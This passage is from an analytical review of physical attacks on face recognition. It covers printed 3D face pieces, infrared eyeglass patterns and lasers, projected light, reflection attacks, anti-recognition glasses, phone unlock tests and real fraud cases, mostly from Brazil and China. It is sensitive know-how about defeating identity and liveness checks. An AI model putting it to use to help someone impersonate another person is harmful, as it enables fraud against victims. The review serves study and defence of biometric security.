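Better transfer explains only part of the small search's advantage. With pieces that covered only the eye area, the morphable model succeeded on 99% of pairs on ResNet50, the recogniser used to design them, against 65% when the points could move freely. If free movement had merely tied the piece too closely to ResNet50, it should have done best there. The large search therefore seems to get stuck before it finds a good solution, even for that recogniser. The researchers' plots of the search support this explanation, because the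 morphable version improved faster and ended at a better score.

Covering the nose as well as the eyes made the pieces much more effective. On the commercial service, a morphable piece over the eyes and nose succeeded on 88.5% of pairs, compared with 52.5% for one over the eye area and 44.3% for one over the lower face. The researchers therefore favoured the eye-and-nose shape for the physical tests.

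### Fifty pairs in front of real systems

For those tests, the researchers made printed pieces for 50 pairs of attacker and target. The paper does not give the number of different people in the pairs. The researchers first sent pictures of the wearers to three commercial recognition services, which score similarity up to 100. The table shows the average scores.

| Recognition service | Without the piece | With the piece |
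|---|---|---|
| First | 22.21 | 82.45 |
| Second | 8.50 | 84.20 |
| Third | 24.09 | 74.87 |

These are very large rises on services whose internals the researchers did not know. The paper gives neither the services' thresholds nor the share of pairs above them, so the rises do not show how often the attack succeeded. An average of 75 could mean that every pair scored about 75, or that 40 pairs scored 90 and the other ten scored 15. The services' scales may also differ, so the second service is not necessarily the easiest to fool.

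The researchers then sent pictures to four commercial PAD services, which passed 46, 48, 41 and 48 of the 50 as genuine, an APCER of 82% to 96%. The services did not ask the user to blink or turn, and they had no depth or infrared data. The pictures showed a living person whose face was mostly uncovered, with real skin, hair and background, so many of the usual signs of a photograph or screen were missing. Yang and colleagues did not report how many genuine users the services flagged, so it is unclear how strict the services' settings were.

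The most realistic test used four complete devices. Two were phones with colour and depth cameras, and two were access control systems that also had infrared cameras. An attack succeeded only if the device recognised the wearer as the target and accepted the face as real. The researchers withheld the makers' names and did not clearly match the results to the devices. They tried all 50 pairs on one device, but only ten randomly chosen pairs on the other three, where they had to enrol each target separately.

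| Device | Pairs accepted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-1 | 23 of 50 | 46% | 33–60% |
| S-2 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| S-3 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| S-4 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |

The intervals in the last column do not come from the paper. They use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three successes in ten, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or roughly 11% to 60%. All four intervals include every rate from 40% to 59%, so the results are consistent with every device accepting about half of all such pairs and give no good reason to call S-4 safer than S-3.

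The true uncertainty is probably larger. Wilson's formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but a volunteer who appeared in several pairs may have been unusually easy or hard to disguise. The paper also does not report how many attempts each pair had. If the wearers could try repeatedly, the chance of success on a single attempt would be lower than the table suggests.

Even so, the rates are high by industry standards. The stricter of the FIDO Alliance's two levels for remote identity checks allows an IAPAR of up to 7% for any one kind of attack object, and the lowest interval in the table starts at 11%. The full-head silicone masks did worse on two commercial recognisers, although the comparison is rough because the systems and thresholds differed.

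### Why the devices stopped more attempts than the services

On the online services, the wearers scored 75 to 84 on average and PAD passed at least 82% of them, but the device tested on all 50 pairs rejected more than half.

The researchers report that 33 of the 50 pairs scored above that device's default match threshold of 70. The recogniser rejected the other 17 wearers. PAD stopped 10 of the 33, and the remaining 23 passed both checks.

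A high average score can hide failures such as the 17 rejections. An attacker who beats the threshold by 20 points with one target will still be rejected with the next if that score is one point short, and the printed pieces evidently worked much better for some pairs than for others.

The device's attack check stopped 30% of the 33 wearers it checked, while the online presentation attack detection (PAD) services stopped between 4% and 18%. The most likely explanation is that the device had better sensors, since it examined a person in front of it and the services received a picture. But with only 33 wearers, the device's true rate could be between about 17% and 47%, so it may have been no stricter than the strictest online service.

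There is no such breakdown for the other three devices, so nobody can tell whether S-4 rejected seven wearers because its sensors were good, its threshold was high or the ten pairs were difficult.

### How much of the effect is copying

Yang and colleagues present AT3D as an adversarial object, but the search begins with the coefficients of the target's face, so the piece is a copy of the target's eyes and nose, posed to fit the attacker, before the program changes anything. The researchers tested how much this starting point matters. The table gives success rates on digital photographs, again with pieces computed against ResNet50.

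| Starting shape | Starting colours | ArcFace | MobileFace | CosFace | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 48.25% | 64.75% | 34.00% | 45.25% |
| Attacker's | Attacker's | 42.75% | 56.50% | 29.75% | 41.50% |
| Target's | Random | 79.25% | 88.50% | 55.50% | 80.50% |
| Target's | Target's | 86.25% | 91.50% | 61.25% | 84.75% |

Starting from the target's face instead of noise raised success on the commercial service from 45.25% to 84.75%. The target's shape with random colours was enough to produce most of that gain. But the researchers did not test the target's colours on another shape, so the colours alone might have worked nearly as well.

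The starting point also accounts for most of the method's advantage over flat patterns. In the corresponding test, an ordinary flat pattern succeeded on 33.5% of pairs on the commercial service and on 64% to 95% on the three research recognisers. When the morphable model started from noise, its success rate was about 12 percentage points higher than the flat pattern's on the commercial service but lower on all three research recognisers.

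The researchers say that starting from the target's face helps because the finished piece is usually closer to that face than to random noise. The program also limits how far it can alter the face, so a search that begins at the target probably ends near it. A further experiment fits this explanation. Pieces computed against ArcFace succeeded on the commercial service 87% of the time when the program could adjust both shape and colour, 84.25% when it could adjust only shape, and 77.5% when it could adjust only colour. The coefficients it could not adjust presumably stayed at the target's values, and removing this large part of the search lowered success by at most 9.5 percentage points.

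The results don't establish that copying supplies 40 of the 85 points and computation the other 45. A search that starts from noise still optimizes for similarity to the target, using only face-like shapes, and may rediscover some of the target's features. Part of the 45% would then come from resemblance too. Some of the 40 points credited to copying may also come from computation, because a good starting point may help the program find a better adversarial shape.

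Yang and colleagues do not report testing a plain printed copy of the target's eyes and nose, made without any search. Such a test would largely show how much of the effect comes from copying the target's features. The closest available test is by Xiao and colleagues, who pasted a glasses-shaped strip of the target's photograph onto the attacker's photograph. On the four recognisers they had not used to compute their patterns, the strip's success rate was 53% to 71% of that of their best face-like patterns. If the same held for printed pieces, copying would account for more than half of the effect on a recogniser not used in the computation. This is a rough guess, because the strip was flat, digital and smaller than a piece that includes the nose.

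Their results also show that a conventional search can add little to a copy of the target's face. A pattern that started from the target's face, and could change each colour value by at most 40 steps out of 255, succeeded on 25.3% of pairs on one commercial service and 7.5% on another. The pasted strip, which required no computation, succeeded on 24.3% and 9%. The search did help on CosFace, where it raised the success rate from 37% to 49.8%.

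Computing a patch's design may help more against some recognisers than others. In tests by Kaznacheev and colleagues, the piece of a stranger's forehead that often hid people from FaceNet hid them from ArcFace in only about 6% of cases, compared with 80.7% for the computed patch. But they had designed the patch using ArcFace's own scores, which an attacker at a locked door could not see, and dodging recognition is easier than impersonating someone.

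Part of the rise in similarity may come simply from covering part of the attacker's face. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found that masking areas that include the eyes and nose can greatly increase the similarity between different people, because it removes the features that tell them apart. Including a blank printed piece in the AT3D tests would have measured this effect. Covering the face could hardly explain a rise from 8.5 to 84.2 alone, but it might explain some of the difference between a piece over the eyes and one that also covers the nose.

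AT3D is therefore best described as a partial copy of the target's face that a computer has adjusted to suit a different wearer. The copied strip sits among the attacker's own cheeks, mouth and jaw, and the search can exaggerate or shift its features to compensate for them. This could be why the partial pieces compared so well with the silicone masks, which imitated the whole head but were not adjusted for the wearer.

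Engineers can train a recogniser to disregard a strange pattern, but a recogniser that disregarded a good likeness of someone's eyes and nose would also have trouble recognising that person. So the more a piece works by resembling someone, the more the defence depends on PAD.

### Work since 2023

AT3D remains the standard example of a printed 3D piece. *Face De-Identification*, which covers 112 methods, lists only AT3D and Face3DAdv under 3D meshes, and *Adversarial Camouflage* also cites AT3D as its example of a printed piece. No one appears to have published a replication of AT3D or a test of a similar piece on a current phone.

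*Adversarial Camouflage* describes a related method, ProjAttacker, which projects a computed 3D mask onto the face, so nothing has to be printed. Kaznacheev and colleagues mention NatMask, a method for natural-looking 3D masks that misled four recognisers. Neither repeats the AT3D experiment of wearing a printed piece in front of complete devices.

Later descriptions make the original result sound cleaner than it was. The survey *Face De-Identification* summarises the physical tests as evasion of four PAD services, two phones and two access control systems. This is true of some pairs on every system, but the survey omits that the devices rejected 41 of the 80 attempts counted in the original paper. A replication would be useful because, as the survey points out, the field has no standard tests that combine colour, infrared and depth cameras, and few checks of whether a result on one system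 holds on another. The survey adds that how well a piece works depends directly on the print resolution and how the material reflects light, so another laboratory could get noticeably different results from the same computed design.

Nobody has measured how people would react to someone wearing one of these pieces. Yang and colleagues call theirs natural-looking based on pictures and the smoothness of the computed surface. People's reactions may not matter at an unattended door, but a guard at a staffed one would see a printed piece stuck over the middle of the wearer's face. The studies in which people overlooked silicone masks all used masks that covered the whole head and had no edge across the cheeks.

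## Infrared accessories and reflected images

The access control systems tested with 3D-printed pieces had infrared cameras to help check that a face was real. Some systems also recognise people from pictures taken in near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red that people can see. A camera with its own near-infrared lamp can photograph a face in a dark room, and changes in the room's lighting barely affect the picture.

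That steadiness was one reason to expect such systems to be harder to fool. Another was that a near-infrared picture has one brightness value per pixel instead of three colour values, so an attacker has fewer numbers to change. Cohen and Sharif tested this expectation in *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023). They used the same kind of printed eyeglass frames that Sharif had worked on earlier, this time with patterns in shades of grey.

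### Patterned frames in the dark

The six recognisers in the study compared a near-infrared picture with a gallery of ordinary photographs, one per person, and named whoever scored highest. They had no threshold. To impersonate someone, a wearer therefore had to score higher against the target than against everybody else in the gallery, with enough of a lead to survive printing and wearing. Cohen and Sharif added a penalty to the objective for this:

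(1/k) · Σ max(0, s_c − s_t + τ)

Here k is the number of people in the gallery, s_t is the wearer's similarity to the target, s_c is their similarity to person c, and τ is the margin by which s_t should exceed s_c. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the target scores 0.50. Someone who scores 0.45 adds 0.15 to the sum, while someone who scores 0.25 adds nothing because they already trail the target by more than 0.2. In digital tests on one recogniser, attacks using the full objective succeeded 91.01% of the time, compared with 84.37% for a search that only raised the target's score.

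Two men and a woman, aged 28 to 31, then wore the printed frames in a dark room. Each person had a separate pattern for each combination of recogniser and aim, and the researchers took ten pictures of each pattern. The table gives the number of successes out of 30 pictures.

| Recogniser | People in gallery | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | 361 | 28 | 30 |
| LightCNN-DVG | 361 | 30 | 29 |
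| LightCNN-DVG | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| LightCNN-DVG | 10 | 30 | 23 |
| LightCNN-Rob (defended) | 361 | 29 | 11 |
| ResNeSt | 361 | 30 | 27 |

Dodging worked in 98.3% of pictures overall and impersonation in 77.8%. The paper's abstract gives a dodging rate of at least 96.66%, which is correct for the defended recogniser, but the rate for LightCNN was slightly lower, at 93.33%.

Of the 18 impersonation patterns, 12 succeeded in all ten pictures and two in none. On the defended recogniser, which had extra training on faces with computed patches, one pattern succeeded every time, one succeeded once and one never did. The average success rate of 36.66% on that recogniser is therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would work for another wearer.

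These results show that near-infrared recognition is not inherently safe, but they don't show how often a working system would fail. Five of the six recognisers are versions of one network, LightCNN, and the attackers knew the internals of all six. When the researchers computed a pattern on one LightCNN version and tested the worn frames on another, dodging succeeded 23% to 63% of the time and impersonation at most 37%. Patterns computed on the LightCNN versions dodged the sixth recogniser, ResNeSt, in 0% to 13% of pictures, and impersonation never transferred between LightCNN and ResNeSt in either direction.

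Like the tests of the first printed eyeglass frames, these tests used no match threshold. A wearer "dodged" if anyone else in the gallery scored higher, and a successful impersonator might still have scored below a sensible threshold. Cohen and Sharif name Apple's Face ID and Windows Hello as widely used near-infrared systems but tested neither, and their tests included no PAD. They acknowledge that three people in one room are a narrow sample.

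### Infrared light on the face

In 2013, IAPP's *Privacy visor blocks facial recognition* described battery-powered goggles from Japan with infrared lights that created "noise" across key areas of the face. The inventors wanted to protect people from being photographed in secret. Many ordinary camera sensors record some infrared light, which people can't see, so the wearer's face could look normal in person but not in a photograph.

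In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) put small infrared lights on a cap and pointed them at the wearer's face. The light appeared as pale purple spots on an ordinary colour camera. In a five-second video of one wearer turning his head, the software found no face in any frame, so the lights, like the early dazzle makeup, prevented detection rather than recognition.

For impersonation, the researchers computed where the spots should fall and how bright they should be to bring the wearer closer to a target. The wearer then adjusted the lights for up to ten minutes while a computer showed the distance to the target as measured by FaceNet, whose internals the researchers knew. All four attempts succeeded. Converted to cosine similarity, the scores rose from 0.32–0.36 to 0.38–0.46. The threshold was about 0.38, and one attempt passed by only 0.004.

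The starting scores were already close to a match because the researchers drew the four targets from people whose faces fell just short of matching the wearer's. In a larger simulation with three attackers, the computed spots succeeded for 73% to 76% of targets in that closest group, about 47% in the next closest and 14% to 19% in the one after that. The "over 70%" in the paper's abstract refers only to the closest group. The researchers excluded targets who were even less similar.

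The infrared light also posed a risk to the wearer. Zhou and colleagues estimated that it was about 50% stronger on the skin than sunlight, so they did not recruit a larger group, and their one experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure.

Whether a camera records infrared light depends on its design. Zhou and colleagues thought that most street and phone cameras did, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues note in their survey that filters inside cameras often block it. They add that these attacks work better for dodging than for impersonation. Some of the early devices also fail against better software. When a later team ran two modern face detectors on published pictures of the Japanese goggles, both found the faces.

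### Light aimed at the camera

In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, that later team, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), built a small infrared laser into a pair of glasses. The laser shines into the camera instead of onto the face. Its light scatters through the camera's lenses, leaving a bright spot and faint rings across the picture. A bystander sees an unaltered face because the interference exists only inside the camera.

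As the laser gets stronger, more of the picture blurs. At some strengths the software identifies the wearer as somebody else, at others it finds no match, and at still higher strengths it cannot detect a face. Avoiding detection helps the wearer hide from a street camera, but not get through a gate that opens only after checking a face against a list of banned people.

Aiming a laser at the camera without planning rarely worked. Five wearers were each tested at 190 laser strengths, and on average 18 of those strengths let a wearer dodge FaceNet. Impersonating a chosen person worked much less often. The researchers tested 15 wearers at each strength, or 2,850 combinations, against five randomly chosen targets. Three of the targets were matched 22, 17 and 6 times, and the other two were never matched.

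The researchers improved on this by simulating the laser's effect on photographs of the wearers. They used the simulation to choose promising laser strengths and, for impersonation, the wearers best suited to a particular target. The paper gives an example success rate of 80% within about eight seconds. But the planned attack assumes that the attacker knows the recogniser, the camera and the faces in the gallery, and can choose among several accomplices. Someone who must pass as one specific person using only their own face may fail, like the wearers who never matched two of the five targets.

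Impersonation was far easier when any person would do. On one system, all 15 wearers could match at least one person in a database of 1,000. With that many possible matches, this is weak evidence that a wearer can choose whom the system mistakes them for.

### Visible patterns from a projector

In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), Nguyen, Arora and colleagues projected a computed pattern of coloured light onto people's faces. Unlike infrared, this light was visible to anyone in the room, but it let them produce a detailed pattern instead of a few spots and change it for each target without making a new object.

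Fifty people tried to impersonate others at a strict threshold that accepts one stranger in 10,000. Of the 25 who tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson, 23 succeeded on FaceNet and 21 on SphereFace, two public recognisers whose internals the researchers knew. Fifteen succeeded on a commercial recogniser, using patterns computed on FaceNet. In separate dodging tests, all ten participants succeeded on the two public recognisers and seven succeeded on the commercial one.

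These are counts of people, and the rule for success was generous. Each person moved naturally in front of the camera for about 30 seconds, and a single picture above the threshold counted as a success. That rule suits a door that unlocks at the first match but not a test of dodging recognition, for which the paper gives no separate rule. Some attempts failed because the projection covered so much of the face that the software no longer detected it, or because the room light was too bright for the projection to show.

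Nguyen and colleagues did not test any PAD methods, though they suspected that those designed for printed photographs and masks would work poorly under changing light. Their results are most relevant to unattended devices, because a guard would be unlikely to miss a coloured pattern shining on someone's face.

### Two faces in one picture

A reflection can also mix the attacker's face with another one before the light reaches the camera. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, borrowed the idea from Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden actor so that a transparent figure seems to stand on the stage. In their version, the glass stands between the face and the camera and reflects a picture of the target. The camera records

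I_captured = (1 − R) · I_face + R · I_ghost

where R is the share of light that the glass reflects. Unlike most of the attacks in this section, this one requires no calculation against a recogniser. The target's real features do the work, which makes the reflection closer to a copying object than to an adversarial one.

The researchers used photographs of 100 people rather than live participants. A laptop screen displayed each "attacker", the glass added the reflection, and a phone filmed the result, which gave 8,482 frames for analysis. Reflection strength in the videos ranged from zero to full, so averages over all the frames may understate the effect of the strongest reflections. The table shows how often five recognisers matched a frame to the wrong person, at thresholds set for false match rates of 1% and 5%.

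| Recogniser | Reflected target, 1% | Third person, 1% | Reflected target, 5% | Third person, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 0.47% | 0.08% |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0% | 8.35% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0% | 9.30% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% | 6.07% | 20.35% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.46% | 6.73% | 25.34% |

The paper's headline figure is an IAPAR of 32.75%, for ArcFace at the 5% threshold. But most of those matches were to a third person who was neither on the laptop nor in the reflection. IAPAR normally counts only acceptance as the target, and by that definition the figure would be about 7%. Third-person matches are unsurprising at a false match rate of 5%. If the comparisons were independent, a picture compared with 98 uninvolved people would match at least one of them about 99% of the time. Once the reflection had weakened the match with the original face, one of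 these strangers could be the best match.

The better evidence for impersonation comes from AdaFace and buffalo_l, which made no third-person matches. At the 1% threshold, AdaFace accepted the reflected target at least once in 22 of the 100 videos, and buffalo_l did so in 27. This is a real weakness, but the threshold is a hundred times more lenient than the one in the projector study.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that the attack evades PAD. With the reflection at full strength, three detectors passed 94.5%, 89.25% and 79.5% of the frames as live, but they passed 94.25%, 95% and 89.75% without any reflection. The researchers treat the frames without a reflection as genuine faces, but they show a face on a laptop screen, which is one of the oldest attacks PAD is supposed to catch. The detectors were therefore already failing without the reflection, and adding it made two of them slightly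 more likely to catch the attack. The researchers argue that live volunteers would not change their conclusions. That seems doubtful for PAD, because nobody yet knows how a detector that can catch screen attacks would respond to a living face behind a reflection. They did not test a depth camera either.

The third target was software that detects morphs, digital blends of two people's photographs. A fraudster can put a morph in a passport so that both people match the photo. The researchers trained four morph detectors and set each to flag 3% of genuine pictures. They then compared the share of reflections the detectors missed with the share they missed of 100 digital morphs.

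| Detector | Reflections missed | Digital morphs missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.96% | 40% |
| ConvNeXT | 20.44% | 0% |
| EfficientNet | 50.50% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.20% | 100% |

ConvNeXT and EfficientNet caught every digital morph but missed many reflections, so a detector that works on one kind of blend may not work on the other. The other two detectors did better on reflections, but only because they were already poor at catching morphs. The reflections also worked poorly as morphs, which are meant to match both people. At most 0.39% of frames did so.

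According to the paper, the attacker might look fairly normal to a human observer, or blurry, or partly hidden by a reflection. The observer would also see a sheet of glass and a lit screen in front of the camera, so the attack is mainly a concern for unattended kiosks and doors.

### Glasses sold to block recognition

Companies already sell glasses that are supposed to interfere with face recognition, and these also rely on infrared light. Help Net Security's *Zenni ID Guard disrupts unwanted infrared facial tracking* (2025) describes a lens coating that reflects up to 80% of near-infrared light, by the maker's measurement. PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* (2026) covers sunglasses from another company, Solir Optics.

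In tests reported in 404 Media's *Zenni's Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses Are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age*, the coating on Zenni's glasses worked as designed, blacking out the wearer's eyes in infrared photographs and making it impossible to unlock an iPhone by face. 404 Media warned that an ordinary daylight photograph of the wearer could probably still be matched.

The security research group IPVM tested glasses of this type and a $25 pair of ordinary sunglasses on five video recognition systems. According to the summary in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Blocking Glasses* (2026), neither pair defeated any of the systems, and the special glasses did no better than the cheap ones. CaraComp sells face recognition software, so it has an interest in this result, but the explanation is simple. Most cameras in shops and streets record visible light, where the coating hides no more than ordinary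 sunglasses do, and the forehead, nose, mouth and jaw remain in view.

CaraComp also mentions infrared tests in which matches fell by about 90%. But it says that under the kind of lamp night-vision cameras use, the glasses hid no more of the face than ordinary sunglasses would in low light. The benefit seems to depend on how much a system relies on infrared light from around the eyes. A phone's face unlock relies on it heavily, but there the glasses mostly inconvenience the owner, who wants to be recognised.

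## Tests at real checkpoints and recorded crimes

In December 2019 Kneron, a San Diego company developing its own face recognition technology, said that its staff had fooled payment terminals and transport gates in public use. Unlike laboratory researchers, they could not choose the sensors or thresholds. But Kneron published very little about the tests, and press accounts disagree about what its staff did.

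*Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* (Roberts, 2019) reported that high-quality 3D masks worked for purchases through Alipay and WeChat, China's two main payment services. It also reported that a photograph on a phone screen was enough to fool a self-boarding terminal at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam and systems at railway stations in China. *Paper Masks Are Fooling Facial Recognition Software* (Holmes, 2020) instead described a printed mask at a Schiphol passport gate, and mentioned a border checkpoint in China rather than railway stations.

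What an impostor would need to get through depends on the kind of gate. Biometric Update's *Vision-Box platform enables biometric boarding at Schiphol Airport* describes a trial in which volunteers scanned their passport, boarding pass and face at a kiosk, then boarded without showing any documents. At a gate like that, an impostor who could imitate an enrolled passenger's face would need nothing else, while a passport gate also requires the passport. It is not known which kind of gate Kneron tested.

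Kneron showed The Verge a video of some of the tests but asked it not to publish the footage. *Researchers fooled Chinese facial recognition terminals with just a mask* (Peters, 2019) describes one tester, who wore a mask of his own face. The video is therefore evidence that the terminals failed to notice a mask, but not that the mask would have worked for another wearer, whose head might have been a different size or shape. The terminals also asked for digits of the tester's phone number, and a station turnstile required his identity card. Peters could not tell whether the mask had worked on every attempt, so there is no way to calculate an acceptance rate.

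Kneron said its masks failed to fool Apple's Face ID, Huawei's face recognition and Kneron's own system. Apple and Huawei used structured light, which projects a pattern onto the face and measures depth from how the pattern bends. Kneron said the systems it had fooled used a single colour camera. However, EqualOcean's *3D Printed Masks are Fooling Facial Recognition on Alipay and WeChat Pay* says both payment services used 3D recognition. If so, the masks also got past a depth check, which would be a more serious result.

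The payment companies' replies did not settle this. EqualOcean reports that Alipay asked Kneron for details, but that Kneron took down its video without providing any. WeChat said it had defences against photographs, videos and masks, and both companies promised to compensate victims in full. Three months earlier, Alipay had said that no photograph, however realistic, could trick its system (Zhu, 2019, *Alipay responds to risks of facial recognition payment*). Kneron's tests do not contradict that claim, because its staff used masks at the payment terminals.

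Kneron had a commercial interest in the result. Its chief executive accused other companies of "taking shortcuts at the expense of security", and its own product was among the few that passed. Holmes reports that a month after the story spread, Kneron announced it had raised $73 million from investors including Alibaba, which founded Alipay. Guards had permitted the tests at security checkpoints, so they did not show whether a masked traveller could get past staff.

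### Printed heads and photographs against phones

Tests of phones are easier to check because anyone can buy the same model. Several testers tried to fool the facial recognition on Apple's iPhone X, released in 2017. Wired's *We Tried Really Hard To Beat Face ID—and Failed (So Far)* (2017) describes one failed attempt. That November, the Vietnamese security firm Bkav announced that it had unlocked the phone with a mask, according to Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple’s iPhone X* (2017).

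Bkav's vice-president demonstrated the mask to Reuters several times, and it appeared to work each time. But Oman Observer's *Vietnamese researcher shows iPhone X face ID ‘hack’* (2017) reports that he declined to set up the phone from scratch and try again. Face ID can adjust its stored record of a face over time, so a phone that has already been exposed to a mask may accept it more readily than a new phone would. Later that month, Bkav (2017) announced a second mask, which cost about $200, and said it had enrolled the owner's face with the strictest settings on. The security expert Bruce Schneier had no doubt about the first result, although nobody had independently confirmed it. He wrote in *Apple FaceID Hacked* (2017) that it was no cause for alarm.

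In 2018 the Forbes journalist Thomas Brewster tried a life-size 3D-printed model of his head on five phones. It unlocked the four Android phones, made by LG, Samsung and OnePlus, but did not fool the iPhone X or Microsoft's Windows Hello. The LG phone became harder to fool after a software update during the test.

Many newer phones fail a much easier test, a printed photograph of the owner. Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that such a photograph unlocked 133 of the 208 phones (64%) tested by the British consumer group Which? since October 2022. The failure rate was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Which? describes the nine-percentage-point drop in 2025 as a 13% improvement, which is relative to the 2024 rate. The 2025 rate was still higher than the 2023 rate.

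The Dutch Consumers' Association reported a similar result in July 2026. A photograph had unlocked 92 of the 133 phones (69%) that it had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale, according to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026). The figure was 43% three years earlier. Some phones appear on both groups' lists, so the two results are not fully independent. Both groups test different models each year, which could account for some of the rise.

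Some phone makers have made face unlock harder to fool. A photograph unlocked phones in Samsung's Galaxy S25 range but not in the S26 range. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 resist photographs without a depth sensor, using an ordinary camera and better software. Other makers have mostly relied on warnings. Xiaomi warned buyers about photographs on 26 of the vulnerable phones that Which? tested, and Fairphone said it was reviewing its wording. Honor and Motorola told Which? that they offer face unlock for convenience and recommend other methods where security matters.

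Android also limits the damage by not letting apps use its weakest class of biometric check to sign users in or confirm important actions, as Which? explains. A thief with a photograph of the owner could therefore read messages and email but usually could not use the photograph to approve a bank payment. The thief might still use the email account to reset other passwords.

Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reports that RealAI, a Chinese team that grew out of Tsinghua University, put a computed adversarial pattern on a pair of glasses and unlocked 19 of 20 phones within 15 minutes. The exception was an iPhone 11. The team also passed the face checks in some government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in the phone owner's name.

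This suggests that computed objects can fool ordinary products, and far more of them than the two phones tested with AT3D's printed pieces. But RealAI computed the pattern from a photograph of the owner, and Kang gives no result for a plain photograph on the same phones. In later consumer tests, photographs alone unlocked more than half of the phones, so a plain photograph might also have unlocked many of the 19.

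### What offenders have used

The best-documented cases involve quite different kinds of deception. In the table, "face check" means a recogniser together with any attack detection it had.

| Case | What the offender had to get past | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver, 2010 | Airline staff | Silicone mask and another man's boarding pass |
| Bank accounts, Barueri, Brazil | Face checks in banking apps | Photographs attached to a dummy |
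| Government accounts, Brazil, 2025 | Face check with liveness detection | Probably manipulated video |
| Office attendance, Wenzhou, China, 2025 | Face check on a clocking-in machine | Paper masks of colleagues |
| Phone accounts, Brazil, reported in 2026 | Telecom companies' face checks | Deepfakes |
| Identity fraud, Brazil, reported in 2026 | Remote face checks | People who resembled the victims |

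The 2010 passenger, a Chinese man in his early twenties, boarded the plane disguised as an elderly white man and took off the disguise in its washroom. Airport staff seem not to have checked his identity while he was disguised, so the case is weak evidence that a mask can defeat such a check, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Maclean's, in *Young Chinese boarded Air Canada plane dressed as elderly white man*, reported that he had swapped boarding passes with a man in his fifties, apparently after going through security. Gate staff noticed his young-looking hands but did not ask for photo ID, according to CityNews' *Young man boards Air Canada flight wearing disguise* (2010). He showed them only the boarding pass and a frequent-flyer card.

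The passenger's mask was a standard costume model, so it did not copy the face of the man whose boarding pass he carried. He also had help from an airport worker whose duties included checking documents at boarding gates. A Hong Kong court later sentenced the worker to three years in prison for his part in the smuggling. Canada's border agency called the incident an "unbelievable case of concealment". Arab News reported that impostors in earlier cases had only tried to match someone's hair, clothing and height.

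The Wenzhou case is a much clearer example of a copying object that fooled a machine. According to The Star's *China public servants use face masks to bypass facial recognition* (2025), a resident accused neighbourhood committee staff of printing colleagues' faces on paper masks so that one person could clock in for several. The Star reports that they wore the masks, while MustShareNews' *Community officials in China allegedly use printed masks to falsify attendance records* reports that they held them up to the machine. A surveillance camera above the machine filmed the staff.

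These allegations of misconduct at work were still unproven in December 2025, and the local government had promised to respond by the end of that month. The method was already known in 2022, when the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily reported that printed faces costing a few dollars worked on some machines.

Police in Barueri arrested a man they accused of attaching large photographs of victims to a dummy, using it to pass the face check on the victims' bank accounts, and then taking out loans. Finextra's *Cops arrest man for taping photos to a dummy* reports that officers seized a pile of such photographs. If the accusation is right, the photographs got past both the recogniser and any attack detection in those banking apps.

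The largest of these cases concerns gov.br, the platform Brazilians use to log in to government services. On 13 May 2025 the Federal Police launched Operation Face Off against a group it suspected of taking over other people's accounts. According to Brownpipe's summary of the police statement, there were five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants across nine states, and the suspects could be charged with unauthorised access to computer devices and criminal association. Brownpipe writes that the suspects "simulated the facial features of third parties", which could describe a mask, a photograph or a video.

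Other accounts are more specific but further from the investigation. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025) describes artificial blinking, smiling and head-turning that got past liveness detection, which suggests manipulated video. It says the group used the accounts to claim money owed to others and to obtain loans. *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (Souza Júnior, 2025) puts the number of accounts at about 3,000 and mentions hyper-realistic masks as well as deepfakes and simulated videos. But it is a legal opinion column, and its mention of masks is weak evidence that anyone wore one. Making a new mask for each of 3,000 victims would also have taken much more work than using software to generate videos from their photographs.

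Most of the other recent Brazilian cases also seem to be digital. In October 2024 the Federal District's police operation DeGenerative AI dismantled a gang that specialised in breaking into bank accounts. O Popular reported arrest warrants for three people suspected of using AI to try to fool the face checks on 259 accounts at a digital bank. OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026) describes a group that used deepfakes to pass telecom companies' checks, took over victims' phone lines and got into their financial accounts. Sending false video into the system this way is an alternative to wearing a physical object, and the offender never has to appear in front of anyone else's camera.

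Some fraudsters use lookalikes instead of physical objects or fake videos. The OECD's *Criminals Use AI Facial Comparison to Commit Identity Fraud in Brazil* (2026) reports that the credit bureau Serasa Experian found criminals using face comparison software to search for lookalikes who could pass an identity check. Serasa Experian sells fraud prevention, so it benefits from attention to the problem, but the method is plausible because any large collection of faces contains accidental lookalikes.

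### Computed objects: rare or unnoticed

None of these cases involved a confirmed adversarial object. Deepfakes are also computer-generated, but their makers copy the victim's face instead of calculating a pattern to exploit a recogniser. The closest example, RealAI's glasses, was part of a test.

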